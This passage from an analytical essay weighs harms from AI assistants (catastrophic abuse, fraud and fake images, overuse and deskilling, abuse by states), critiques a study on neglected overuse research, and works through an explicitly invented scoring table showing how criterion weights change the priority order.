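2. They also work on whatever makes a product more attractive. Users want true answers, but an assistant that tells people to log off loses traffic.
3. A violent image is easy to identify, whereas a fading skill leaves nothing to flag.
4. Companies and academics prefer problems on which they can show quick progress. Detecting dependence means following a person across many conversations.
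5. Universities rely on the AI industry for money, computing power and ideas, so their research follows its agenda.

They say the list relies heavily on their own perception, and they don't test it. The second explanation fits the finding that companies warn investors about system failures far more often than about harms to society. The fifth explanation is harder to judge. An academic may avoid the subject just because a good study takes years and needs a psychologist.

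Keyword searches also miss relevant work. For deskilling, the listed search terms were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". The titles *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* and *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* contain none of these terms, so a search would find such papers only if their abstracts contained one. The main search also didn't cover the human-computer interaction conference where the survey of critical thinking among knowledge workers appeared, though Chalkidis and Søgaard checked one more conference, on fairness and accountability, and found similar trends. Their sample of company documents also left out OpenAI's October 2025 post on emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

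These gaps probably don't overturn the main finding. If the search found only one relevant paper in ten, there would be 100 relevant papers, still under 5% of the safety papers. But the finding covers only AI conferences and model documents, so it doesn't show that nobody studies overuse.

Chalkidis and Søgaard want assistants to ask users more questions, suggest stopping when someone relies on them too much, and in serious cases enforce a time limit. A time limit is technically easy, since providers already cut off free users at a quota to save money. It is much harder to justify for adults, who may reasonably object to a company deciding how long they can talk to an assistant.

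### Criteria for setting priorities

Neglect alone doesn't make a harm important. Five criteria help to compare harms:

- **Severity** is how badly each victim suffers.
- **Number affected** is how many people suffer the harm, or how many probably will.
- **Reversibility** is whether victims can recover. A company can refund an air fare, but nobody can recall a leaked database of people's political opinions.
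- **Choice** is whether the victims accepted the risk. An adult who lets an assistant write every letter did, but a benefits claimant didn't. A 14-year-old is somewhere in between.
- **Remedy** is whether anyone can already prevent or repair the harm.

Whether a harm has a remedy can raise or lower its priority. A lawmaker looking for gaps sees a harm without a remedy as urgent, but an agency with a small budget may do more good by tackling a harm it knows how to reduce. People may therefore disagree about priorities even when they agree on all the facts.

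### Four harms that could come first

Catastrophic abuse has the most obvious claim to priority, because society can learn from a bad chatbot and fix the next one but may not recover from an engineered pandemic. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a few rules could reduce the risk considerably. But nobody knows how likely such an event is. The main laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners from using AI, though it tested weaker models than today's. Developers and lawmakers already give this harm more attention than most, so further effort may achieve less here than elsewhere.

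One reason to put harm to third parties first is that people may take risks with their own lives but not with other people's. A woman whose colleague uses an assistant to make a fake nude image from her photograph gained nothing from the technology and could not have avoided the harm by using it more carefully. Such harms are also already happening to identifiable people. But the distinction between harming oneself and harming others is not always clear. A clerk who loses the ability to read a file by relying on an assistant can also harm claimants who depend on that clerk's judgement. Harms to third parties may also look more common than they are because journalists find them easier to report.

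Overuse could come first because so many people are exposed. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users lost a skill they needed, that would be 12 million people. Overuse can also lead to misuse, as in the benefits office. The trials found losses after minutes or weeks, but nobody has shown that assistants cause lasting harm on such a scale. Some skills may be safe to lose, and a government that restricts adults' use for their own good could do more harm than the overuse.

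Abuse by states differs from other abuse because the state controls the usual remedies. Someone whom the police have marked for "control" can't go to them for help, as a fraud victim could. A government that silences courts and journalists also makes every other harm harder to correct. The main doubt is whether AI policy can do much about state abuse. The worst offenders won't obey foreign laws, they can run open models themselves, and they persecuted people long before AI assistants existed. Rules would mostly restrain democracies, which have other safeguards. That is a good reason to expect less from such rules, but democracies also misuse their powers, and they can change their own laws.

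### What the public and experts worry about

Public opinion is only a rough guide to priorities. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios based on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of visible failures in an assistant's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of developers' earlier choices, such as how to collect data. They wanted governments, companies, users and the public all to help deal with the risks.

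Li and colleagues also cite a survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues in which people considered most chatbot risks unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. People seem to notice what they have personally experienced, so their opinions are useful evidence about everyday misuse but poor evidence about secret surveillance or a slow loss of skill. Protecting children is popular with legislators. California's Senate passed an earlier version of SB 1119 by 39 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

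Expert opinion is difficult to summarise because most published lists don't rank risks. The percentages in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's repository, for example, are based on the number of entries about each risk, not on how much it worried the authors. An author who lists five kinds of cyberattack and one kind of dependence adds five entries on malicious use and one on over-reliance, even if dependence worries them more.

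### How the weights change the order

A simple scoring exercise shows how much the choice of which harm to act on first depends on values. The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 5, with 5 the strongest reason to act first. Fraud and fake images represent harm to third parties, because abuse by states also falls mostly on third parties.

| Criterion | Catastrophic abuse | Fraud and fake images | Overuse | Abuse by states |
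|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Number affected so far | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of reversing the harm | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Lack of choice | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Lack of a remedy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Each harm's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its criterion's weight. Criteria without a weight in the next table split the remaining weight equally.

| Weights | Catastrophic abuse | Fraud and fake images | Overuse | Abuse by states |
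|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 | **4.2** |
| 60% on severity | **4.3** | 3.3 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 60% on number affected | 2.3 | 3.8 | **3.9** | 3.6 |
| 40% on number affected, 40% on lack of choice | 3.2 | **4.2** | 2.9 | 4.1 |

The scores stay the same, but each harm ranks first under one set of weights. Abuse by states ranks near the top under every set because it scores at least 3 on every criterion, while overuse ranks first only when the number of people affected gets the most weight.

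Changing what a criterion means can affect the ranking as much as changing its weight. If the agency with a small budget reverses the last row of scores, so that an available remedy counts as a reason to act, catastrophic abuse ranks first under equal weights with 4.0 and abuse by states falls to third with 3.4. The scores also depend on who the victims are. For children, lack of choice in overuse might fairly score 4 instead of 1, which would raise the total for overuse under equal weights from 2.8 to 3.4.

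A more serious flaw in adding scores is that a scale from 1 to 5 hides enormous differences. A pandemic scores only one point more for severity than wrongful imprisonment, and its score for number affected counts only people harmed so far. Multiplying the chance of an event by its death toll avoids this problem. If an attack that would kill ten million people has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, which would outweigh most other harms from assistants. With a chance of one in a million, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. Researchers cannot distinguish between those two probabilities using a laboratory trial with 153 beginners.
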